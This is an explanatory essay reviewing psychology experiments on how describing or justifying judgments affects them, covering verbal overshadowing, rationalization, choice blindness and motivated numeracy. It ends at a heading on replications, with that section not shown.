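Two explanations remain for the cases in which discrimination falls, and Chin and Schooler (2008) review the evidence for both in *Why do words hurt?*. The first is that words replace the image, so a person who has written "thin face, dark hair" relies on those words at the line-up, including any that were wrong. The second is that describing a face changes how people look at faces in general. People normally recognize a face as a whole but can only describe it feature by feature, and they may still be looking at individual features when the line-up appears.

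Some results fit the first explanation well. The harm was greatest when experimenters made people fill 25 lines with description, even if they had to guess. In another experiment, people tasted a wine and later had to pick it out from others. Only regular wine drinkers with no training did worse after describing it. They could taste more than they could put into words, whereas non-drinkers had noticed little that they couldn't describe, and trained tasters had the vocabulary.

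Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes add that descriptions written after 20 minutes contained fewer distinguishing features. They gave the descriptions to 128 students who hadn't seen the film and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. With descriptions written straight after the film, 14% succeeded, compared with 3% for the later ones. This is weak evidence, because the difference is between about nine students and two, and guessing would have given 12.5%. The early descriptions barely helped, and the later ones may have led students to the wrong men.

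Several other findings don't fit the first explanation well. The quality of a description often doesn't predict whether its writer recognizes the face. Describing one face can also make people worse at recognizing another that they saw but didn't describe, even though they have no words about the second face to replace their memory of it. In one experiment, describing a car had the same effect. Caution can't fully explain the effect on undescribed faces either, because Brown and Lloyd-Jones measured discrimination separately from caution and found that describing one face reduced discrimination for twelve others.

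Macrae and Lewis produced a similar effect without any description. They showed people large letters made up of small ones, such as an S built out of Js. People who named the small letters were then worse than a control group at finding the robber, and people who named the large ones were better. Listening to music or working on a maze between the description and the test can also remove the harm. This is easier to explain if describing temporarily changes how people look at things than if it overwrites their memory. In the 1990 experiments, the harm shrank when people had little time to look at the photographs. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, take this as support for the view that the visual memory survives alongside the words.

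So words probably don't destroy the image, though they may still compete with it. The shift towards features explains more, but Chin and Schooler admit that hardly anyone had tried to measure the shift itself. They expect different mechanisms to operate in different situations.

### Reasons for liking jam

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to taste and rate several strawberry jams, and had some of them first analyse why they felt as they did about each one. The ratings of students who simply tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with those of expert tasters, with a correlation of 0.55 according to a second-hand account, Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*. The ratings of students who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts'.

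In a second study, Wilson and Schooler compared 243 students' choices of college courses with earlier student evaluations of those courses. Some of the 243 analysed their reasons, others rated every course on every attribute, and the rest did neither. The first two groups' choices matched the evaluations less well than the third group's. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons drew students' attention to the wrong criteria, while rating everything made the courses seem more alike, because most courses have both strengths and weaknesses.

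Both studies share a weakness, which is that they judged people's answers against expert opinion, and disagreeing with experts about jam is not a mistake. Timothy Wilson and his co-authors raised this objection themselves and designed the next experiment to address it by asking people how happy they were with their choices.

### Posters on the wall

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat perched on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". The researchers randomly assigned some women to write down why they liked or disliked each poster, and others to write about their studies and career plans. All the women rated the posters and were then told, unexpectedly, that they could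 take one home. They chose in private from rolled-up copies, so that nobody would see which one they took.

In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) among those who had given reasons. About 25 days later, a researcher phoned and asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The average of these answers, in standard scores, was 0.26 for the control group and −0.26 for the reason-givers. The reason-givers had at first rated the poster they chose at least as highly as the control group had, so the difference was not due to less initial enthusiasm.

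The proposed explanation is that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgments. Asked why they like a painting, they mention reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, but these may have little to do with why they like it. They then adopt the opinion that those reasons support. For example, a woman who enjoys a Monet may only be able to say that haystacks are dull, and so choose a poster of a cat on a rope instead. Weeks later, she has forgotten her reasons and her original taste has returned, so she may regret her choice.

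The women's notes fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters, which the control group didn't much like, as for disliking them. Their reasons were more evenly divided for the paintings. The more favourable a woman's reasons were, the higher her ratings (an average correlation of 0.93). That correlation is weak evidence that giving reasons changed minds, because people who already liked a poster would also write nice things about it. The stronger evidence comes from the random assignment.

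If giving reasons did harm by leading women to the wrong poster, those who gave reasons and still took a painting should have been as happy as control women who took one. But they scored −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the control women. Women who gave reasons and took humorous posters did have the lowest score, −0.45, but there were only six of them. These subgroups are too small to settle the question, and they were formed by the women's own choices. Listing a picture's faults may also spoil it a little, whichever picture one takes.

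Each group had only about 20 people, so the published figures probably exaggerate the effect, as they did in the bank robber study. The 2014 replications tested only faces, so they can't confirm or correct these figures. The effect has some support from Wilson's other studies, where people who analysed their reasons also changed their attitudes, and those attitudes predicted their later behaviour poorly.

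A changed preference isn't necessarily worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues say that examining one's reasons could be useful when the first reaction is a racial prejudice or a fear of public speaking. They expect it to do no harm when people judge a can opener, because the reasons people can give for liking one are probably the real ones. Knowing about the subject also seems to protect people. Giving reasons lowered satisfaction mainly among women who had taken few art courses, although the difference between them and the other women was not statistically significant. Paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it does not seem to disturb it.

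### From faces to arguments

Faces are an extreme case of something hard to put into words. People can recognize thousands of faces but describe hardly any of them well enough for a stranger to pick out. An argument is already in words, so someone can write that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises without losing any information. On reasoning problems, having to justify an answer can help.

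The experiments whose tasks were most like judging arguments gave mixed results. Schooler and colleagues found that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems but not at problems that can be solved by step-by-step analysis. That pattern may not hold for everyone. In a study by Kim, thinking aloud made East Asian Americans, but not European Americans, worse at reasoning problems.

In another experiment, people read pairs of stories and judged how well they matched. Some pairs shared only surface details, such as names and places, while others had the same underlying structure. People who had to list reasons for their judgments rated all the pairs as better matches and were worse at telling the structural matches from the superficial ones. Surface details are easy to point to, so this looks like the same effect as in the poster experiment.

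Schooler himself writes that he got the effects on insight problems, analogies, music and maps more easily at first than later, which is a reason for caution about these extensions. The effect on faces declined in the same way, and it took dozens of laboratories to find out how much of it was left.

If the mechanism is right, explaining a judgment about a text should carry little risk when the question is whether a proof is valid or a date is correct, because the reasons a person can state are the ones that count. The risk should be higher when the question is whether a story is moving or an explanation is clear, particularly for readers with little practice in criticism. Asked to justify a preference between two essays, such readers may cite length, headings or a spelling mistake, and then come to prefer the essay that does better on those features. The experiments with posters and jam make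 this prediction plausible, but the experiments on faces give it little support, since much of what they found was reluctance to pick anyone at all.

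## Reasons found after the verdict

In the poster experiment, the women wrote down their reasons before they chose, but people often choose first and explain themselves afterwards. Rationalization means finding reasons for a judgment or act after settling it on other grounds. Someone who buys an expensive camera on impulse and then tells a friend she needed it for work is rationalizing.

Motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach, can start before a person has an opinion to defend. Someone who hopes a camera is worth the money may read the good reviews closely and skim the bad ones. In *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2023) had students read an interview with a politician and then told them whether she shared their politics. How much the students wanted to like her predicted how their opinion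 of her changed next, even though they only reviewed their earlier thoughts and learned nothing new.

A reason found after the verdict can still be an honest justification. For example, someone might solve the bat-and-ball problem immediately and only then work out why the answer is right. This justification is honest because they would have dropped the answer if the arithmetic had shown it was wrong.

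Rationalization and motivated reasoning can overlap. In a reply to Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel describe Dana, who gets $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that the cashier once sold her a damp newspaper, so it is fair to keep the money. Her excuse comes before the act and may make it possible, but her wish for the money has already determined her conclusion.

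### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence that people can misjudge the causes of their own choices comes from a study presented as a consumer survey. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

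In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the frequency of the related answer, in this case "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students almost never mentioned the memorized words. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and instead infer the causes from general ideas about what usually influences such judgments. They found that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment named much the same influences as the participants did. If the participants had been observing their own minds, their answers should have differed from the outsiders' guesses.

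Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Nisbett and Wilson admit that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In the detergent experiment, about half the students who gave the related answer would have given it anyway, so "my mother uses Tide" may have been a good explanation for them.

The philosophical critique *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's followers confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs and that the last one felt softest, without knowing why it did. This seems right, but she still could not say whether she would have chosen differently if the pairs had been in another order, which is what an outsider most wants to know.

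The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer, who also replied to Cushman, think that rationalization is rare and mostly confined to choices between nearly equal options. The stockings are an extreme case because they did not differ in quality. The experiment therefore shows that people can sincerely give the wrong reasons, but not how often they do so when the options differ.

### Thinking without learning anything new

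Thinking can strengthen an opinion even when nobody asks for a defence of it. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) gave 64 students descriptions of imaginary people, using four or eight adjectives for each person. The students rated how much they liked each person, from −7 to +7. The researchers then showed each student descriptions that the student had rated 3 or 4 points above or below zero. Some students spent the next 90 seconds thinking about the person, while others filled in an unrelated questionnaire. All the students then rated the person again.

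Attitudes became more extreme 52% of the time after thought and 39% of the time after distraction. The difference came from the short descriptions, which had four adjectives. Ratings of these moved 0.53 points away from neutral after thought and 0.34 points towards it after distraction. Ratings of the eight-adjective descriptions moved slightly towards neutral in both groups.

Tesser and Cowan's explanation is that people fill in missing details to match their first impression. Someone described as honest and kind soon seems generous too, and a short description leaves more to fill in. In an earlier experiment by Sadler and Tesser, people who thought about a partner they liked or disliked listed more thoughts that agreed with their attitude. But Tesser and Cowan found no such difference in their own students' lists, perhaps because everyone had unlimited time to write them.

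Tesser's group also found the effect with political issues and news photographs. Later work supports it but suggests it is modest and has limits. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) found that the effect reversed when people had too much time, apparently because they struggled to come up with more thoughts and lost confidence in the ones they had. Min's dissertation (2005) found that merely thinking about a topic made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing reasons made them slightly less so.

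The students had no new facts, so an even review of the old ones should have made their attitudes milder about as often as more extreme. The short descriptions suggest a lopsided review, though it moved ratings by only about half a point on a 15-point scale. A more extreme attitude isn't necessarily a worse one, and nobody can check how likeable an imaginary person is.

### Arguing alone and arguing together

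The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that people reason in this lopsided way because reasoning did not evolve for use alone. The argumentative theory, which Mercier and Sperber set out in 2011, has four steps:

1. Reasoning evolved mainly to let people persuade others and judge other people's arguments.
2. A speaker needs reasons for their own side, so people look mostly for those. They also settle for weak ones, because a listener can always object.
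3. A listener needs to tell good arguments from bad ones, so people judge other people's reasons more strictly and more fairly than their own.
4. A person who thinks alone therefore piles up weak reasons for an existing opinion, while people who disagree can correct each other by talking.

Some direct evidence supports the second and third steps. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, cite an experiment in which only 5% of people changed their answer after justifying it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, passed off people's own arguments as someone else's and found that people then judged them more strictly. However, according to Discover's article on the experiment, about half of the participants noticed the trick. The researchers excluded these participants, who tended to be the better reasoners. On fairness, Mercier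 and Sperber (2019) describe a test in which equally strong arguments came from people the participants either trusted or distrusted. The source didn't seem to affect how good the participants thought the arguments were.

Most of the evidence for the last step comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel also has an even number. Most choose the vowel and the even number. The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

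Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024) asked 239 Argentinian students to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises, either alone or in groups of three to five. Their paper, *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, also lists three earlier comparisons of individuals and groups on this task.

| Task | Correct alone | Correct in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wason task, first comparison | 9% | 70% |
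| Wason task, second comparison | 9% | 50% |
| Wason task, third comparison | 20% | 63% |
| Arguments that were valid | 68% | 81% |
| Arguments that were invalid | 74% | 70% |

A group might succeed simply because one member already knows the answer and the others adopt it. If 9% of people can solve the problem alone, a group of five has a 38% chance of including at least one of them, so this explanation can't fully account for groups that succeed 50% or 70% of the time. If 20% can solve it alone, the chance is 67%, which is enough to explain the third comparison.

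*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports experiments in which many people switched to the right answer after receiving only an argument for it. This suggests that group members who adopt the right answer are not all giving in to the most confident person. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier) found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but hardly or not at all when they could only see each other's answers.

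Discussion also takes time, which might help by itself. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* reports a test of this, using a problem about how far emissions must fall to stabilize carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Ten minutes of discussion in groups of four significantly improved people's answers, but the same time spent in solitary reflection or in discussion in pairs did not.

Carbone and colleagues compared discussion with written reflection in 111 students who judged two false and two true news stories. The accuracy of their judgments of false stories, measured on a six-point scale, rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after a three-person discussion. It rose from 3.88 to 4.08 after students wrote down their own arguments, but this change was not significant. Judgments of true stories did not improve and may have become slightly worse, so some of the gain on false stories could be general scepticism. The result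 is only suggestive because the study used so few stories.

In Massolo and colleagues' first study, groups did worse than individuals on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, getting about 50% right instead of 61%. One such argument reaches the true conclusion that some writers are not famous women, but this doesn't follow from its premises. The difference is less certain than it appears, because the analysis counted each group member separately although each group gave a single answer. In a second study, groups were again no better than individuals on these arguments. Perhaps nobody objects to an argument when everyone already believes its conclusion.

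The theory allows for this kind of failure, since it says that discussion helps when people disagree. But if its claim about solitary thought means that people can't correct themselves, it is too strong, because people working alone in the two-response experiments corrected some of their wrong first answers. The success of groups also doesn't show why reasoning evolved, since discussion would help people with different views even if reasoning had evolved for solitary planning. And most of these problems have right answers that one person can demonstrate to another, which is seldom true of a choice between two paintings.

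### Learning from one's own instincts

Mercier and Sperber explain rationalization as a by-product of the need to persuade. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that it also helps people who have nobody to persuade. People act partly from instinct, habit and social norms, which evolution, experience and culture have shaped to be useful. These influences contain information that a person may never have put into words. When people ask what beliefs or desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopt them, they can use that information to plan.

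Cushman's example is a person who instinctively recoils from a snake without knowing that snakes can be venomous. If she explains her reaction by deciding that snakes are dangerous, she has the cause wrong, since no such belief made her recoil. But the belief is useful, and she can now warn a child. Cushman calls this a useful fiction and compares it to an inference by Bayes' rule:

P(belief | act) = P(act | belief) × P(belief) / P(act)

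Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that snakes are dangerous, and expects to recoil from 90% of dangerous animals and 10% of harmless ones. After recoiling from a snake, she should raise her estimate to 50%. If she recoiled from harmless animals as often as from dangerous ones, her estimate should stay at 10%. Rationalizing therefore teaches people something only if the impulse behind the act is a good guide to the facts.

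People often rationalize impulses that have no useful history. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz imagines a man who hides his credit card debt from his wife and tells himself that the truth would upset her too much. His excuse comes from a wish, and believing it may end his marriage. Altay and Mercier suggest that people rationalize largely to protect their reputations, because they do it less in private than in public. They also cite classic experiments in which people who had done a boring task came to believe that it wasn't so boring.

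There is also little evidence for the benefit Cushman attributes to rationalization. He suggests that Fijian women who avoid certain seafood in pregnancy because of a taboo could, by rationalizing the habit, come to believe correctly that the seafood is dangerous. Dahl and Waltzer reply that most of the women already believed this when researchers interviewed them, so they may have been acting on a reason all along. It isn't clear from the interviews whether the belief or the habit came first. Cushman describes how rationalization could be useful but doesn't show that it usually is.

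De Neys welcomes the argument because it addresses a puzzle for dual-process accounts. In these accounts people are reluctant to deliberate, yet people go to some trouble to justify answers they have already given. De Neys suggests that the effort is worthwhile because a stated reason persuades others better than a feeling does, and he thinks it may also have the private benefit Cushman describes. But he uses "rationalize" for justifying right answers as well as wrong ones, so the value of explaining why the ball costs 5 cents does not justify the rationalizing of the man with the credit card debt.

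### Telling rationalization from correction

An observer who hears only a person's final answer and reasons can't tell whether the reasons led to the answer. Recording the first answer as well, as in the two-response experiments, shows whether the person corrected it. If the answer stayed the same, the reasons may still be an honest justification, so the observer has to test the reasons themselves.

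One way to test for rationalization is to refute the person's reason. Ellis and Schwitzgebel point out that someone who is rationalizing will offer another, because the real basis of the opinion was never open to discussion. This test isn't conclusive, since people can have several good reasons, or a sound intuition that they explain badly. But someone who is just as confident after four of their reasons in a row have been refuted was probably not relying on any of them.

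Researchers can also test a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. In a study that Dahl and Waltzer describe, 81% of people said it would be wrong to push one person to their death to save five others, and nearly half of them explained that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. When the story instead said that the victim had tried to kill the five, only 27% of people called it wrong. That reason evidently mattered to the verdict. In the stockings experiment, by contrast, something that nobody mentioned affected the choice.

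These experiments show what influences people on average, not whether a particular person is rationalizing. To judge that, an observer can ask whether the person would accept the same reason from someone else. Dana would not have accepted her excuse from another customer, because she would have thought it plainly wrong for them to keep the $20.

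## Defending choices one did not make

In 2005, researchers at Lund University in Sweden asked people to choose between two options, secretly gave them the one they had rejected, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Many people didn't notice the switch, a failure the researchers called choice blindness, and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The stocking experiment showed only that people were wrong about their reasons on average, but this method can show that a particular person gave a reason that could not have led to their choice.

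### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick:

1. The experimenter holds up two photographs. Behind each one is a hidden card showing the other face.
2. The person points at the face they find more attractive.
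3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve.
4. The person picks up the card, which shows the face they rejected, and explains why they chose it.

People noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and invited anyone who then claimed to have noticed a switch to pick out the switched faces. Including these later reports, people noticed at most 26% of the switches. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% were confident that they would spot such a switch.

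Some people had 2 seconds to look at each pair, others had 5, and others could take as long as they liked. The last group noticed more switches, though they still missed most of them. People explained their choices only afterwards, so the experiment didn't test whether thinking before a choice improves it.

Johansson and his co-authors also compared people's explanations of switched choices with their explanations of ordinary ones. The two kinds were about equally long, and raters who didn't know which were which found them equally emotional, detailed and confident. People were no more likely to be lost for words after a switch. Some explanations of switched choices mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say, for instance, that he liked her dark hair. Others still described the face originally chosen, for example by praising a smile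 when the woman in the switched photo wasn't smiling.

People can explain a choice they didn't make as fluently as one they did, so a fluent, confident explanation is poor evidence that the stated reasons produced the choice. This doesn't show that ordinary explanations are false, since someone who chose a face for its smile would sound much the same as someone who invented that reason.

### Moral and political statements

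Faces are hard to put into words, so the explanations may have sounded alike partly because many were vague. Moral opinions are a tougher test, because people can argue for them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and came off, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. For example, a statement that large-scale government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden as a way of fighting crime and terrorism now said that it ought to be permitted. The ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly supported a ban now appeared to strongly support surveillance.

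People then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which the researchers had reversed. They noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, and just under half counting those they later claimed to have noticed. In all, 69% missed at least one. More than half of the participants (53%) argued at least once for the opposite of their original view, according to the unanimous judgments of three raters who read the explanations without knowing the original answers. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very end of the scale.

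Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) asked people about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. While a person filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in another that favoured the opposite side, then stuck it over the person's answers. This changed 6.8 answers on average. The 113 people who got altered forms explained about four of the altered answers each and corrected 22% of them. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of people accepted a total that put them on the other side.

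In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues did something similar in the street and online before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Researchers have since tried the method on many other judgments, including, in 2026, people's ratings of AI answers.

| What the researchers switched | People with switched answers | Switches that people noticed |
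|---|---|---|
| Choices between faces | 120 | 13% at the time, at most 26% in all |
| Moral statements, Sweden | 160 | 41% at the time, just under half in all |
| Political answers, Sweden | 113 | 22% |
| Political answers, Argentina, face to face | 56 | 40% |
| Political answers, Argentina, online | 2,472 | 45% |

The online figure is probably a little too high. Rieznik and his co-authors counted a switch as noticed if the person wanted to change the answer, but people also wanted to change about 7% of the answers that nobody had switched.

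### How long the new preference lasts

A person who accepts the wrong face may also come to prefer it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick with 40 people and then let them choose from every pair again. Without a switch, people chose the same face 93% of the time, so their first choices were far from arbitrary. After a switch, they chose their original face again only 57% of the time. They later rated the faces one by one on a 10-point scale. On average, they rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points above the other when there had been no switch, but only 0.2 points above it after a switch.

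Psychologists had long reported that people like an option more after choosing it, but critics pointed out that the choice may just reveal which option they liked all along. In these experiments, the researchers decided which choices to switch, so people's existing tastes can't explain why their preferences shifted towards a face they had rejected.

For political opinions, the change can last at least a week. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people at Lund rate political statements on a tablet. The experimenter then went over four answers with each person, including two that the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out and confirmed their answers, while the others also explained them. People corrected about half of the switches. Both groups'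 opinions shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was still there about a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had given explanations. A second experiment with 232 people had the same outcome.

The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so having to explain an altered answer seems to have strengthened its effect. The extra time that people who gave explanations spent on the altered answers may be responsible, rather than the explanations themselves. But the result fits the poster experiment, in which people seemed to adopt the opinion their stated reasons supported.

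The change doesn't always last. Strandberg and his co-authors note that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study using faces, found a short-term change in preferences but none after a week.

People also don't always draw the larger conclusion that their altered answers suggest. In the Swedish election study, voting intentions moved 16 millimetres towards the other side on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 2 millimetres among 47 people whose answers were unaltered. About 10% of people switched sides and 19% became undecided. Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% were open to changing sides, but that figure includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. The researchers revealed the trick straight afterwards, so they couldn't tell whether anyone would have voted differently.

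In Argentina, none of the 56 people surveyed in the street who had a preferred candidate changed their mind. Online, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that was not significant. Some people in the street said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, or that the questions had missed what mattered to them. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reported that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment. People may accept an altered opinion on petrol tax and still support the same party.

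### Noticing without saying so

People may notice a switch but keep quiet to avoid accusing the experimenter of cheating. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled this out. In the study of moral statements, people could also correct an answer without accusing anyone, by saying they had misread the question. Politeness to an experimenter can't explain why people let more than half of the switches pass in the online study, where no experimenter was present, and it doesn't easily explain why opinions were still different a week later.

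*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people notice more than they say. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen. On eight occasions, the computer showed them the wrong photograph for 5 seconds before they explained their choice. They pointed out 56% of these switches at the time. The researchers later told the participants about the switches and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet. The participants recognized 83% of the switches they hadn't mentioned, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the pairs that had no switch.

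Ten people never mentioned a switch during the task. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen. These people were going along with what they took to be the task rather than being blind to their choices.

Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the wrong photographs. Some may still have worked out which pairs the computer had switched only after hearing about the trick.

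Grassi and his co-authors also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, and found that they widened after switches even when people said nothing. This is weaker evidence, because pupils might react to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of. An earlier team saw the same reaction and attributed it to mental effort. Rieznik and colleagues found a similar sign of doubt in the online study, which they interpreted as unconscious detection. People's average confidence was 74 out of 100 in switched answers that they let stand, and 80 in comparable unswitched answers.

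The first experiment by Grassi and his co-authors made noticing easier than the original card trick did. It had eight switches instead of three, the photographs were easier to remember than faces, and there was no sleight of hand to make the switch seem impossible. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic involving food and drink, says that the original effect works better with a live experimenter than on a screen. The second experiment used black-and-white faces, and its 23 participants recognized only 29% of the switches they hadn't mentioned, while wrongly picking 9% of the other pairs. So the 13% figure from 2005 probably understates how many switches people noticed, but most people probably didn't see through the card trick.

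Whether participants notice the swap without saying so matters a great deal for the claim that people don't know their own choices, but much less for how far to trust their explanations. Someone who knowingly makes up reasons for choosing a photograph they rejected has still given fluent reasons that played no part in their choice.

### Weak preferences and poor memory

People may also accept a switch partly because they hardly cared which option they got, and there is good evidence for this. In the second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, people reported fewer switches when the two faces were similarly attractive or when they were less sure of their choice. The researchers also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the switches. In the Argentine online study, people noticed about a quarter of the switches when they had barely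 agreed or disagreed with the statement, but many more when they had felt strongly.

But people can miss switches between very different things. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) switched jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen in a supermarket. According to the magazine The Psychologist, shoppers often failed to notice that they were tasting grapefruit jam instead of cinnamon-apple. The magazine also reports that a test of whether they lacked motivation found no difference in how often they noticed.

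Poor memory is another likely cause. Someone who can't remember which of two strangers' faces they pointed at may still know what they find attractive. Memory probably also explains much of the difference between the two experiments by Grassi and his co-authors, in which people recognized far more of the unmentioned switches with colour photographs than with faces.

Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for the results with moral statements, because someone firmly opposed to email surveillance should object on reading that they support it, even if they have forgotten their rating. Those who instead argued for surveillance may have had no firm opinion, or may have seen good arguments on both sides. Hall and colleagues suggest that this flexibility isn't always a fault, since extreme certainty about a complicated issue can be suspicious.

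People also seem to infer what they chose partly from what they did. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people chose faces by moving a mouse. When they reached the face they wanted by the wrong movement, they often rejected it, with great confidence, and their later preferences changed too. The card trick may work for the same reason. People saw themselves point at a photograph and then picked up what seemed to be the same one, so they had little reason to suspect a swap.

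## Political belief: too little thinking or biased thinking

People disagree about political facts as well as political values. Research could in principle show whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime, yet American liberals and conservatives tend to give opposite answers. Psychologists have two main explanations for why people get such facts wrong, and the two lead to opposite predictions about whether deliberation helps.

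The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people err mostly because they think too little. On this lazy-reasoning account, people believe a false headline because they go by a first impression without asking whether the story is plausible. Deliberation should therefore make them more accurate, whichever party the headline favours. *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) cites earlier findings that people who tend to deliberate are better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines favour their own side.

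Dan Kahan of Yale Law School thinks that people err because they reason in their group's favour. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so being wrong does that person no harm. But someone whose opinion seems disloyal to friends and colleagues can lose their trust and even lose work. People therefore have an incentive to believe what their group believes, and good reasoners are better at finding support for it. On this account, deliberation should widen the gap between the parties. Kahan and his colleagues apply it only to the few facts that have come to signal membership of a group. Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics work, for example.

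### A skin cream and a gun ban

Kahan and his co-authors showed 1,111 American adults a table of made-up results and asked what it showed. In one version, the table came from a test of a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream didn't work, since 75% of the patients who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Comparing just 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, can wrongly suggest that it did. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream did work. The rest saw the numbers presented as results from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, where crime had either fallen or risen.

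Overall, 59% of people chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. The researchers also gave everyone a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a readiness to use it. Among the top tenth of scorers, 75% solved the skin-cream problem, but only 57% solved the gun-ban problem.

Politics made no difference to answers about the cream. On the gun ban, liberals did better when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when it showed that the ban increased crime. Among people who answered three numeracy questions correctly, those who would welcome the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who wouldn't. The gap was 45 points among people who answered seven correctly. Kahan and his co-authors call this motivated numeracy. The two gaps differed by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the size of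 the difference was very uncertain even in the original data.

Their explanation is that the misleading comparison comes to mind easily, and people accept it without thinking further if it supports their politics. If it threatens their politics, they look for a mistake, but only numerate people are likely to find one. Numeracy therefore helps people mainly when the right answer is welcome.

The philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) objects that this mechanism involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. A conservative who works out the percentages because the first answer looked wrong has reasoned well, and politics affected only whether they bothered to do so. If that is right, the numerate people who got the problem wrong stopped too early, and more thought should have helped them, as Pennycook and Rand would predict.

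### What happened when others repeated the test

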